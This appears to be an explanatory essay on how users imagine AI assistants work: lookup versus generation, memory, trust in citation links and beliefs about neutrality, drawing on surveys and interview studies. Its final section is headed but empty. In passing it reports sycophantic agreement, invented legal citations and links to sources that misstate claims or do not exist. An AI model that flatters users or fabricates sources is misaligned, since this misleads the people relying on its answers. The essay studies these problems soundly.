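# What users believe AI assistants do, and what they actually do

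## How an assistant produces an answer, and what a folk theory of it is

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a product that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Its central part is a language model, a large network trained on text that produces new text piece by piece. The company adds instructions, tools such as web search, a store of facts about the user, and the chat window, which is the only part the user sees. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 49% use such chatbots, up from 33% in 2024 (when the question was worded slightly differently). It also found that 24% use them daily and 42% use them to search for information.

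People who cannot see how an assistant works still form some idea of it, if only to decide whether to check a date it gives or tell it about an illness. They may suppose that it looks up its answers, takes no side, remembers everything they have typed, or remembers nothing. Researchers call such ideas folk theories.

### Why people form folk theories

A folk theory is an informal explanation of how a system works that a person uses to decide how to treat it. The term came into computing from anthropology and cognitive science, and researchers have never quite agreed on what it means. *The Algorithm and the User* (DeVito, Hancock and colleagues, 2018) compares four definitions. All four concern informal knowledge, but they differ on whether a folk theory must give causes and on who can hold one. One limits the term to ideas that circulate "among non-professionals", while another covers any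 intuitive theory a person develops to explain what a technological system does. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the closely related "intuitive theories" as usually incomplete and learned without explicit teaching. A folk theory is looser and often broader than a mental model, which lets a person work out what the system will do if the input changes.

Most of what is known about how people form these theories comes from research on social media. For *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018) interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 about Facebook, Twitter or Instagram, and had them arrange cards to show how they thought the platform chose an audience for their posts. Participants drew their theories from several sources, on and off the platform, and varied a good deal in how ready they were to revise them. The study drew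 on earlier work in cognitive science, which suggests that people theorise most readily about things with a visible top layer and hidden layers beneath, a description that fits a chat window fairly well.

According to the same interview study, people consider a folk theory good enough if it helps them get what they want, whether or not an engineer would accept it. This explains how a false theory can last. Someone who believes that an assistant consults a library of facts will get correct answers most of the time, and each one will seem to confirm the belief. Ordinary use doesn't test the theory until someone notices a wrong answer.

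*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) used focus groups to study where laypeople's theories about chatbots come from. Participants interpreted terms they had heard, such as "machine learning", drew conclusions from their own sessions, and compared the chatbot with familiar objects. Each of these can mislead. For example, "machine learning" can easily suggest that the machine is learning from the current conversation, when the learning the term refers to took place before the product went on sale.

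Unlike a social media feed, a chatbot holds a conversation. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes how people apply to chatbots the habits they use to understand other people, and form what psychologists call a "theory of machine": beliefs about what a system can do, what information it uses and how it will behave next. When participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) explained flattering or authoritative replies, some saw them as attempts at persuasion, while others insisted that the model was merely predicting text. These theories also vary with users' backgrounds and affect what users do next. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites work by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on how users react to nonsensical replies. Users with computing experience saw such replies as errors and carried on, while novices thought the machine was acting on its own and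 found it uncanny.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a tenant types "Is my rent increase legal?" and nothing more, and a second tenant in another city types the same thing. Rent law varies with the place, the date and the type of lease, so neither question can be answered from those words alone. Each reply will depend on what else is in the context, which is all the text the model receives when it answers.

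The context contains text before either tenant types anything. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, starts every conversation in its consumer apps with hidden instructions, including the current date. The version in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-language page that includes the English text, instructs Claude to answer legal questions with the facts a person needs to make their own decision rather than a confident recommendation, and to note that it is not a lawyer. A tenant who gets a guarded reply might conclude that the case is weak, when the caution came from an instruction that also applies to strong cases. If the second tenant reaches the same model through another company's app, that company's instructions replace Anthropic's, and the answer might be a flat yes or no.

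The published instructions are also incomplete. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that Claude Fable 5.1 described rules for ending a conversation that were not in the published text. When Willison asked about them, the model answered that further blocks of instructions are added to the context depending on which features are on, such as memory, past chats and web search. A model's account of its own context is weaker evidence than a company document, but the rules had to come from somewhere, so two users with different settings probably start from different instructions.

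The next part of the context is saved memory, information about the user that the product stores outside the model and adds to the context in later conversations. If the first tenant once mentioned a home town, it may now be in the context with the question. The second tenant may be using an employer's account, where memory may be off. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list memory as on by default for individual plans but off by default for Team and Enterprise plans.

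The conversation comes next, and consists of any earlier messages, any file the tenant has attached, and the question. This is the only part of the context that the user writes, and it can affect the answer more than the rest. Pasting in the lease makes the tenant's question much better. Spending ten messages complaining about a greedy landlord also changes the input, and may produce a reply that favors the tenant for no legal reason. Such unwarranted agreement is called sycophancy.

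The assistant may then search the web. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can search on its own when a question would benefit from current information. It typically rewrites the question into one or more search queries, and may draw on saved memories and a rough location inferred from the user's internet address. In OpenAI's example, a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, and ChatGPT searches for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". Similarly, a question about "my rent increase" could become a query about rent limits in a city the tenant never mentioned. Tenants in different cities should get different queries. But OpenAI also warns that a VPN, which routes traffic through another place, can make the inferred location wrong, so the tenant may get an accurate account of another city's law.

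If an assistant doesn't search, its answer has to come from what the model learned in training, which ends at a certain date. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), a Russian-language page with the prompt in English, says that the model's knowledge is reliable up to the end of January 2026. For matters that may have changed since then, it instructs Claude to warn that its information could be out of date and to point the user to web search. If a city council changed a rent cap in the spring, an answer produced without a search would omit the change, even if it described the old cap fluently.

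The model then generates the answer one piece of text at a time. It processes the whole context and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. If there was a search, it began the same way, with generated text that the software treated as a command. Because the software usually picks partly at random, the first tenant could ask the same question in a new chat, with everything else unchanged, and get a different answer.

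The reply then appears on the screen, sometimes after a filter has checked it and sometimes with links to the pages that the search found. It does not show the instructions or the other answers that were nearly as probable. Both tenants may have used the same trained network, but everything else could have been different.

### Four distinctions

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, a perspective article in *PNAS Nexus*, Lin (2026) offers an easily remembered working model of these systems, based on four distinctions. According to Lin, a misconception arises when someone confuses the two sides of a distinction and draws a wrong inference as a result.

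The first distinction is between the objective on which engineers trained a model and the product that a company later built around it. In the main phase of training, engineers adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a high probability to the piece of text that comes next. The penalty for each piece is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it, so the penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Engineers then adjust the same weights by training on example answers and on people's preferences between answers. After that, the company adds instructions, tools and memory. "It only predicts the next word" is a fair description of the objective but a poor guide to the product. For example, Lin cites a system that gave a language model access to genomics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark,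 while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

Lin's second distinction is between the distribution a model has learned and a single sample from it. Suppose the reply to the tenant has reached "the yearly limit is", and the model gives 60% to "5", 25% to "10" and 15% to "3" (the figures are invented). Software that always takes the most likely piece will print "5" every time. Software that samples in proportion to these probabilities will print "10" in a quarter of cases, and the rest of the paragraph will then explain a limit of ten per cent. A setting called temperature, *T*, adjusts the probabilities. The software raises each one to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one, so at *T* = 0.5 the three options become about 81%, 14% and 5%. One reply is therefore weak evidence of how the assistant would generally answer, and a user who asks once and reports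 that ChatGPT thinks the limit is ten per cent is reporting a single sample.

The third distinction is between three kinds of memory. The weights hold a compressed, imperfect record of the training text and stay fixed while people use the product. The context holds the current conversation and anything the product has fetched, up to a maximum length. Outside storage holds logs, profiles and documents, some of which the product may later copy back into the context. In the tenant's case, general rent law is in the weights, the pasted lease is in the context, and the home town is in outside storage. Asking whether the assistant "remembers" mixes up all three. Lin would instead ask where the product keeps the information and how it reuses it.

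Last, Lin separates competence from agency. A model can perform a wide range of tasks without being an agent that has beliefs, wishes or a stake in the result. This is the least secure of the four distinctions, because it takes a position in an open argument, whereas the first three describe how engineers build the system and anyone with access can check them. Lin states when setting out the working model that current systems lack human-like understanding, unified beliefs and consciousness, but says in the conclusion that the framework does not settle whether they understand or have agency. Those two statements are hard to reconcile. The distinction still gives users a practical rule, that fluent or friendly prose is no evidence of an intention behind it. The participants who saw an attempt at persuasion in a flattering reply had inferred such an intention from the prose.

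### Experts have folk theories too

Lin argues that engineers, like users, can hold folk theories, because "folk" describes the kind of explanation rather than the speaker's sophistication. On this view, "just autocomplete", "stochastic parrots" and "a blurry JPEG of the Web" can all be folk theories, even when professors use them. "Stochastic parrots" was originally shorthand for a broad criticism of the scale of language models, the origins of their data and the harms of their output, and the blurry JPEG was an analogy with data compression. Both became folk theories when people detached them from those arguments and used them as complete accounts of what an assistant is.

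Lin's usage conflicts with the definition that confines folk theories to non-professionals, but it is more helpful here because it lets us test experts' and novices' beliefs in the same way. It also reveals that many users suppose an assistant always looks things up, while some professionals make the opposite error and write as though it never could. Lin examines academic publishers' rules for authors who use AI and finds that SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science warn of gaps in a model's knowledge because its training stopped at a certain date. Lin objects that this overlooks retrieval, the fetching of documents into the context before the model answers. The objection is a little hard on SAGE, whose sentence is about what "some" models "might" do, but the contrast between users and professionals still holds.

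Expertise still has value, as the different reactions to nonsensical replies suggest. Lin's article makes an argument without data of its own, so it cannot show how many experts take the slogans literally. It does establish that a job title cannot serve as the standard of correctness, so another standard is needed.

### What counts as a belief gap

A belief gap exists when a person believes something about an assistant that is false of a given product, with given settings, on a given date. Unless all three are specified, the belief may be neither true nor false.

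In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), interviewees often assumed that a chatbot rephrased online sources or searched databases to find its answers. The paper counts this as a misunderstanding of the mechanism, but correctly notes that retrieval does take place when a product has a search tool. Whether a particular interviewee was mistaken therefore depends on which chatbot she used and whether it searched. *PatchLens* (2026) avoids this problem in a quiz on how language models work. Its item about invented facts has a right answer because it specifies a chatbot "that cannot search the web or use other lookup tools".

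Whether a belief about an assistant is true depends on the date as much as on the settings. For example, the belief "ChatGPT looks things up on the internet before it answers" was false of the free ChatGPT of early 2023. It had no search tool, so every answer was generated, meaning composed from patterns in the weights and the conversation so far. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* describes a search feature, released in October 2024, that drew on outside search providers and material from publishers. By late 2026, search is available on every plan and to people who have not signed in, and it can start without a request. Someone who has held this belief throughout was wrong at first and is now partly right, because the product changed.

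The belief that an assistant fetches an answer and passes it on is only partly right. Assistants do now fetch material for some answers, but they don't simply pass it on. The fetched pages go into the context, and the model then composes a reply that may misstate them. OpenAI itself advises users to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer. A survey question that does not separate fetching from passing on will count some well-informed people as mistaken and some mistaken people as well-informed.

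### Trust, reliance and persuasion

Whether a belief gap does harm is a separate question. To study it, researchers measure three things that people tend to treat as one in everyday speech.

Trust is an attitude towards an assistant, and researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate how much they agree with statements. Reliance is what a person does with an answer, such as accepting it, checking it or acting on it. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong answer. Persuasion is a change in someone's opinion caused by an answer. Researchers estimate it by comparing people who read the answer with similar people who did not, or by comparing the same people before and after they read it.

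Users' trust in an assistant may not match how much they rely on it or how much it changes their opinions, so a study that asked only about trust could miss both. A tenant may rate an assistant two out of seven for trustworthiness and still pay a rent increase because the assistant said it was lawful, which is low trust with high reliance. Another tenant may ask whether rent control is good policy, dismiss the reply as biased, and still end up slightly more in favour of rent control than before.

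One common way to measure reliance is the weight a person gives to advice. The participant makes an estimate, sees the assistant's estimate and then gives a final one, and the weight is the distance moved divided by the distance available:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In-Mind reports an experiment on numerical estimates in which participants gave ChatGPT's advice more weight than their own first guess. For example, a participant who first guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and finishes at 160 has given the advice a weight of 0.6. Participants gave the advice more weight when it came with an explanation or when they could ask for one. They didn't accept everything, though, and discounted the advice when the explanation hinted that it might be poor.

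People with access to good answers do not always rely on them. Lin describes a 2024 randomised trial in which GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 16 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians using conventional resources. Physicians given GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than those using conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. Either they asked it less well than the researchers did or they set aside much of what it offered. In a later trial with the same cases, the doctor and the AI first made separate assessments, and the AI then combined the two. Clinicians in that trial reached 82 to 85% accuracy, against 75% with conventional resources.

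Research of this kind often uses three statistical terms. The effect size *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. A *d* of 0.5 means the averages differ by half a standard deviation. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. Preregistration means that researchers file a dated record of their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

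## The belief that answers are looked up

The belief that an assistant looks up its answers has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, the assistant fetches a finished answer from a database or website. In the weak form, the assistant writes its own sentences, but they report what a set of sources contains. The strong form is false of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude whether or not they search the web. The weak form is false when they answer without searching. When they do search, their answers should report what the sources contain, but users have to open the sources to check.

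Looking up and composing differ most when something goes wrong. A lawyer who looks for a non-existent case in a law library finds nothing. A language model asked for such a case may say it doesn't know of one, if training has made that the likely continuation. Otherwise it produces a plausible case name with a court and a year. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an American lawsuit that Lin cites, lawyers filed citations to cases that an AI had invented, and courts then began issuing orders about the use of AI in filings. Generated answers to the same question can also differ, whereas a lookup would give everyone the same answer. Nor does a mistake have to come from a mistaken source, since a wrong rent limit in a reply may appear in no document.

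The strong form of the belief is partly true. Models can reproduce famous passages and standard legal wording almost word for word, because text that recurs often in the training data has a strong effect on the weights. Lin treats copying as something to check for in each output, and argues that most replies recombine patterns from many sources rather than copy any of them.

### How common the belief is

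In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults, weighted to match the population, with a margin of error of 3.2 points. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an essay based on the full dataset they released, reports what respondents thought an AI does when it responds to a prompt. The most popular choice, at 45%, was "Looking up the exact answer in a database". The intended answer, that the AI guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned, was chosen by 28%. Another 21% chose a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each answer. A prewritten script is also a kind of lookup, so about two-thirds of respondents chose an answer in which the text exists before anyone asks for it.

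The answers do not look like guesses, even though the 28% who were right is close to the 25% that blind guessing would give with four options. People who click at random choose each option about equally often, and only 6% chose the human writer, so random clicking can explain at most about 6% on any option. That leaves at least 39% who preferred the database and at least 22% who preferred the intended answer.

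Regular users did no better than anyone else, with 44% choosing the database and 27% the intended answer. If these are the roughly 30% of respondents who used chatbots at least sometimes, the margin of error for this group is nearly six points, so a one-point difference is not meaningful. The figures do rule out a large benefit from experience.

Frequent users did better on a different item, about how AI systems learn to write. Overall, 39% of respondents chose the intended answer, that the system read huge amounts of text, and college graduates and the youngest adults were also more likely to choose it. A third thought programmers had written down rules for writing, which was the most common mistake among older respondents. Another 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. Anyone who believes this has good reason to believe in the database too, since the typed answers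 would have to be stored somewhere. The belief is partly right, because engineers do train models on example answers that people wrote, but the model learns from these examples and does not store them to deliver later.

The third item asked about the word "hallucination", the usual term for an AI confidently making things up. Half of respondents (51%) knew what it meant, while 21% thought it meant the AI was creating images in its mind and 18% thought it meant too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. Non-users scored 52% and users 49%, again too close to separate. The item tested vocabulary, so it does not show that half the public is unaware that AI can make things up, as the essay concludes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, asked 1,503 US adults about the problem in plain words in May 2025, three months before the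 Searchlight survey. They found that 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. A majority also said that it at least sometimes makes up things that don't exist. Many more people seem to know about the problem than know the word "hallucination".

People can know that an assistant makes mistakes and still believe it looks answers up, since databases and websites contain mistakes too. Kelley and colleagues also asked people in an open question whether they checked AI results. One person did not, explaining, "I trust it because it has access to the entire internet". Another did, saying that AI gets its information from Reddit and other places where anyone can post anything. Both believed that answers come from the internet, but they disagreed about its quality.

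Surveys from elsewhere, and from 2026, contain little that can be compared with the 45%. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 and found that between 63% and 70% trusted the accuracy of chatbots at least somewhat on subjects such as health, elections and legal matters. They did not ask how chatbots produce an answer, and people could have this level of trust whatever they believe about that. Their respondents, recruited through an online research panel, were also unusually experienced with chatbots, as 92.7% had used one, compared with 58% in an Ipsos survey for the BBC that they cite.

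In the United States, YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) found in April that the most common use of AI on its list, at 60%, was to "look up the answer to a question". The wording is the pollster's, but most people would put it the same way. It describes what the user is trying to do, but it can easily suggest that the software looks up answers too. Search engines add to the confusion by showing a composed summary above a list of fetched pages. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026) found that 60% of US adults say they read these summaries. We can't tell from these surveys whether the belief in lookup has grown or shrunk since August 2025.

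### What a well-informed person should have ticked

Searchlight's respondents had to choose one description of what an AI does, although by August 2025 ChatGPT could both fetch web pages and compose a reply from them. The intended answer, about guessing words, was still the right one, because it is true of every reply, with or without a search, whereas no search returns an exact answer from a database for the assistant to pass on. But choosing it took closer reading than people usually give an online poll. A respondent who knew that ChatGPT could search the web had to notice the word "exact", decide that the web is not a database, and accept "guessing" as a fair description of a process that is usually much better than guesswork.

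The 45% who chose the database option probably meant different things by it. Some must have pictured stored answers, which is the strong form of the belief. Others may have known that the assistant searches the web and picked the nearest option. Still others may have been thinking of the training text, which a layperson could reasonably call a database even though the model keeps only a compressed trace of it. The figure is best read as an upper limit on the strong form. It does not measure the weak form, which was not on the list.

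Researchers who write such items for experiments face the same difficulty. In the study *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), some participants received an explanation of how LLMs work and then answered a check question, "How do LLMs generate text?", with "By using search engines" among the wrong answers. The question is sound because it concerns language models, not the products built on them. But it is fair only to people who know that difference. These participants may have known it after the explanation, though most of the public probably doesn't.

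The quiz in *PatchLens* tests this belief with two items, one careless and one careful. The careless item is about how the model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini decides what text to produce. The answer that the model generates each reply from information it pulls from the internet is marked wrong, but all three products can give the model web pages, so that answer is sometimes half right. The careful item specifies a chatbot that cannot search and has just answered a question correctly. The right choice is that the model looked nothing up and composed a reply from what it had learned in training, and the reply turned out to be true. Even here, one of the wrong options is that the model applied facts and rules memorised in training, which many researchers would hesitate to call false.

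The 61 non-experts who took this quiz had just completed one of two interactive tutorials on how language models produce text. One group got 57% of the items right and the other 67%. In the lower-scoring group, distinguishing generated answers from retrieved ones was among the three topics with the lowest scores. The researchers gave no test beforehand, so the results don't show how much either group learned, but the distinction is evidently still hard for people who have just had it explained.

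A better survey would name the product and its settings, then ask separately whether the assistant fetched any documents before it answered and whether it composed its sentences or copied them from somewhere. Only respondents who chose copying would hold the strong form of the belief. Those who think the assistant both fetched documents and composed its answer could say so, instead of having to choose one.

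### What people describe in their own words

Interviewers avoid fixed options by letting people describe or draw the process themselves, but their samples are small. For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024), Zhang, Yao and colleagues interviewed 19 ChatGPT users in 2023 and found three views of how it produces a reply. Four people thought of it as magic: a message goes in, something happens, and an answer comes out. One of them said she had never thought about it before. Eight thought of it as a "super searcher". Six, all with technical backgrounds, described a "stochastic parrot", a single trained model that produces each word in turn from the user's input and the words so far.

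The super searcher is more elaborate than the survey's database. One participant drew a system that breaks the message into keywords, searches for them, and then tries to combine what it finds. Another imagined rules that match keywords to databases copied from the internet. A third thought people helped produce the replies, and a fourth thought the stored data included other users' conversations. In most of these descriptions, the system puts an answer together, so they are closer to the weak form of the belief than to the strong one.

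ChatGPT can now search the web, so the super searcher describes it better than it did in 2023, though a language model does what one participant attributed to rules. The six participants with technical backgrounds did not expect a separate component for gathering information, so anyone who still has that picture of ChatGPT has an incomplete one.

People may also have different theories of how different assistants work. For *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people go through the steps of booking a New York hotel with Gemini and with ChatGPT, and draw where their information went. The drawings fell into four types, according to the chatbot's role. A Key Player handled the booking itself and exchanged data with its parent company. A Medium was only an interface to the company, which did the work. A Representation was the same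 thing as the company. An Agent passed the request directly to a hotel service. For Gemini, four people drew each of the first three types and nine drew the Agent. For ChatGPT, which used the travel site Expedia, all 21 drew the Agent.

These drawings are about the movement of data, so they are little evidence of how people think sentences get written. A hotel search is also a task in which the product really does look things up. Still, 12 of the 21 people changed their theory when the product changed. One supposed that a request to Gemini "went to Google or maybe the database that Google has". People are more likely to imagine a lookup with Google, which is famous for its search engine, than with OpenAI. A poll that asks about "AI" in general cannot show that a person believes one thing about Gemini and another about ChatGPT.

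In focus groups run by Li and colleagues, participants' theories about chatbots covered what they are like and what to expect of them, as well as where their knowledge comes from and how they work. In the interviews with American women about reproductive health, the assumption that a chatbot rephrases online sources appeared alongside widespread uncertainty about how it works. Many people who tick "database" in a survey may have had no firm theory before they saw that option.

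### Links as proof

Assistants that search usually attach links to their replies, and these look like footnotes. *Where Information Comes From*, an interview study by the research organisation Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), covers how people treat these links, among other subjects. CNTI recruited adults in the United States and India who used a chatbot at least weekly and followed current events at least somewhat closely. The interviewees shared their screens, thought aloud as they showed how they used a chatbot, and went back through old conversations, so the researchers did not have to rely on their memories. The researchers give no counts because they chose interviewees for variety, and such a sample cannot show how common a behaviour is.

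Interviewees in both countries had few words for what a chatbot does, so they said that it "reads", "thinks" and "understands". Some meant this as shorthand, but others concluded that if the chatbot has read and understood the page it links to, its reply must agree with the page. Most took the presence of sources as proof of accuracy, and few opened them every time. Typically they hovered over the links or opened the list to see which sites were there, and judged the reply by the sites' reputations. One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". An Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library", and others in India thought that chatbots collect material from Google and YouTube to give a complete picture, which some also believed was neutral.

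Only one person, an American, wondered how much of a reply came from each source, and suggested that a mix of Fox News and CNN that was 70% Fox should be closer to half and half. This question was sharper than anyone else's, but it still assumes that a reply blends sources in measurable proportions. The model doesn't record how much each source contributed, so if the user asked for percentages, it would generate them like any other text.

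CNTI found that people checked a reply when it clashed with what they already believed or when the stakes were high. One Indian interviewee, for instance, checked whether ChatGPT's answers on gold prices matched their own thinking, and people confirmed legal procedures with a government site or a law firm. In a survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% of those who answered the question about checking likewise said they check when a result looks suspicious. People who check only when a reply seems wrong will miss errors that match their expectations.

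Interviewees most often checked answers by comparing two chatbots. This is weaker than it seems, because models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake. Some told the chatbot to use only "verified" or "evidence-based" sources, which might improve the pages it fetches but doesn't make the reply match them. A few followed the links and compared the pages with the reply. Others asked the chatbot to recommend good sources and then read those, which is probably the soundest method, because it uses the chatbot as a search engine and doesn't rely on its answer.

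Well over half of the interviewees said they had received inaccurate information from chatbots at least once, though few could describe a case, and they kept using them. When a reply was wrong, they gently corrected the chatbot and tried again, but they were not this patient with news articles. Several of the errors that CNTI describes involved outdated information: last year's football schedule, links from early 2024, and month-old articles about a fast-moving story. The interviewees noticed these errors because they already knew the subject. Such errors are also easy to reconcile with the belief that chatbots look answers up, since a source can be out of date.

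In surveys, people report more checking than observation suggests. In May 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI at least monthly for *When Should I Trust This?*. In this sample, 94.7% said they verified replies some of the time, 3.9% said never and 1.4% said always. Reviewing the AI's sources was among the three most common methods. This seems to contradict CNTI's findings, but both may describe the same behaviour, because someone who hovers over a link and recognises the site can honestly report having reviewed the sources. The answers also depend heavily on how researchers ask. When Kelley and colleagues asked an open question, 13% of those who answered said in their own words that they always check, far more than the 1.4% in Warren and Eser's survey. Where self-reports and observation differ, observation deserves more weight, even from a small sample.

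Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29. One said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". Another thought that if the chatbot showed high confidence, it must have double-checked, so she would not need to. Some had followed a link to a website that did not exist, and one admitted that in a rush she would probably not click at all.

Whether this trust in links is justified depends on how often the linked page supports the text. The page may not exist, may not contain the claim, may contain it for another city or year, or may support it exactly but be wrong. Hovering over a link helps only with the last problem, and only when the site has a poor reputation. Clicking reveals a dead link, but someone has to read the page to notice that the claim is missing or is about another city or year.

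The share of links that support their claims can differ a good deal from the share of claims that have a supporting link. If a reply about rent makes five claims and attaches links to four of them, and three of the linked pages support their claims, then 75% of the links are sound but only 60% of the claims are supported. An assistant that cites rarely and carefully can score well on the first measure even though many of its claims have no support, and readers who see a row of links will tend to assume that the second is near 100%.

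Reviewing earlier work, Warren and colleagues report that chatbots' citations sometimes misrepresent the source and sometimes refer to sources that do not exist, but do not say how often. A rate from 2023 or 2024 would be of little use for judging the assistants of late 2026, because both the models and the search tools have changed. The evidence does establish that both faults occur and that most users cannot easily notice them. Warren and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people who checked the sources became better at telling when to rely on an answer, though some still accepted wrong ones.

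### The opposite error

It is roughly true that an assistant only guesses words, but its answers can still be informative. Some people who reject the lookup theory conclude otherwise. A weather forecast is a prediction too, and people don't consider it worthless for that reason. How informative a prediction is depends on what went into it. To give a high probability to "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a network has to have encoded something about where the tower is.

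*PatchLens* lets people without technical training see this. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer holds a long list of numbers for every piece of the text. The tool shows which words each list is closest to. In one example, the numbers for "Tower" at layer 20 are closest to "France", with "Paris" in third place. The user then runs a second sentence, "The Colosseum is in the city of", which the model completes with "Rome". If the user drags the numbers from the first sentence into the same layer of the second, the model completes it with "Paris" instead. The numbers therefore carried information about the tower's location, and that information was enough to change the answer. The model neither looked up a stored sentence nor guessed blindly. The tool runs on open models that researchers can inspect, not on ChatGPT or Claude.

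Access to documents gives an assistant more information to use. Lin cites a test on questions about current facts, in which adding retrieved material to the input improved GPT-4's accuracy by between 32.6% and 49.0%. On another test, about the scientific literature, a system that finds and reads whole papers was right on 85.2% of the questions it chose to answer. PhD-level experts, with full internet access and up to a week for each set of questions, reached 73.8%. Both systems still used a language model to predict every word of their answers.

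People who try to correct the public sometimes make this error themselves. CNTI notes that its interviewees speak of chatbots as thinking, then says that chatbots answer from patterns and algorithms and "not based on reasoning". But "patterns and algorithms" describes how a chatbot works, and leaves open whether some of that work amounts to reasoning.

It is unknown how many users make the opposite error and think an assistant's answers are guesswork. The number is hard to estimate from the Searchlight item because the 28% who ticked "guessing what words should come next" include people who understand how a language model works and, very likely, people who make this error. The survey scored both groups as correct.

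## The belief that the assistant is neutral

People who picture an assistant as a library or a search engine have little reason to suspect it of bias. Some chatbot users CNTI interviewed said that chatbots have no opinion. But "neutral" can mean at least four things: that the assistant has no opinions, that its answers have no political slant, that nobody pays to influence its answers, and that it would give anyone the same answer. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

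### Four claims in one word

An assistant asked whether rent control is good policy may list arguments on each side and decline to choose, but it can still change the user's mind. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had Americans chat with one of three versions of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. One was told to lean liberal, one was told to lean conservative, and the third was a control. On the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that scores respondents on an economic and a social axis, the control refused to take a stance on 76% of the questions and came out near the centre. Yet when people talked to it about little-known policies that liberals tend to support, both Democrats and Republicans moved in a liberal direction. This doesn't prove that the control was slanted, because learning what a policy is might have the same effect.

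Political slant is hard to see in an answer that looks balanced. Suppose a tenant asks for a summary of the evidence on rent control and gets three arguments for it and three against, all accurate and equally long. If the arguments in favour rest on peer-reviewed studies and the arguments against rest on landlords' press releases, the summary is still slanted. The tenant can't see this without knowing which sources the assistant left out.

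Fisher and colleagues found something similar when participants divided up a city budget with a model's help. The liberal, conservative and control versions did not differ significantly in how often they used persuasion techniques such as appeals to values, but they differed clearly in what they emphasised. The conservative version brought up safety and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal one brought up equity and vulnerable residents.

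The claim that nobody pays for the answers may not hold for every conversation. ChatGPT carries ads, which OpenAI says do not affect its answers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which lets people who click an ad in ChatGPT start a conversation with an agent sponsored by a business. The business pays for the ad and the agent, but not for the answer above the ad.

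An assistant should give some users different answers, as with the two tenants in different cities. The difference is justified if the fact that changed the answer is relevant to the question. A tenant's city is relevant to their question, but a tenant's political party is not relevant to whether rent control reduces the supply of housing. If an assistant tells a Republican that rent control reduces supply and tells a Democrat that the evidence is mixed, neither is likely to notice, because each sees only one answer. Even screenshots of both answers would not prove much, because replies also vary by chance.

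### How many people believe it

In June 2025 the survey firm Verasight asked 1,000 US adults whether they would describe generative AI as a "neutral" tool. Verasight's *Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral* reports that 39% said no, 35% said yes and 26% were unsure. With a margin of error of 3.8 points, the gap between "no" and "yes" is too small to show which view is more common.

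The wording of the options makes the result hard to use. "Yes" was explained as "It all depends on how it is used", and "no" as meaning that the technology carries assumptions however people use it. This is an old argument about whether tools can be blamed for what people do with them, and it is separate from all four claims. Someone who thinks ChatGPT leans left could still tick "yes" if they believe a careful user can work around the lean, while someone who has never noticed any slant could tick "no" because every model learns from text that somebody chose. The 35% is therefore not a count of people who think assistants have no slant, no sponsors or no opinions.

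In an experiment run in December 2025 and January 2026, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*) asked Americans a more direct question, about slant alone. Respondents said whether ChatGPT has a strong or weak left-wing bias, a strong or weak right-wing bias, or is relatively neutral. Most of those who had received no information about bias had no strong opinion, though Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The respondents had just spent three rounds arguing with ChatGPT, so their answers may differ from what the public would say unprompted.

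Some studies have asked people to judge the slant of answers they have read. Fisher and colleagues asked participants at the end whether their model had been biased. Of those who had used the liberal or conservative version, which was explicitly instructed to favour one side, 54% said "likely yes" or "definitely yes", so nearly half did not recognise the bias. A 2025 study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall measured slant through users' evaluations. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite it among research finding that models' output on American political issues tends to lean left.

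### Measuring slant

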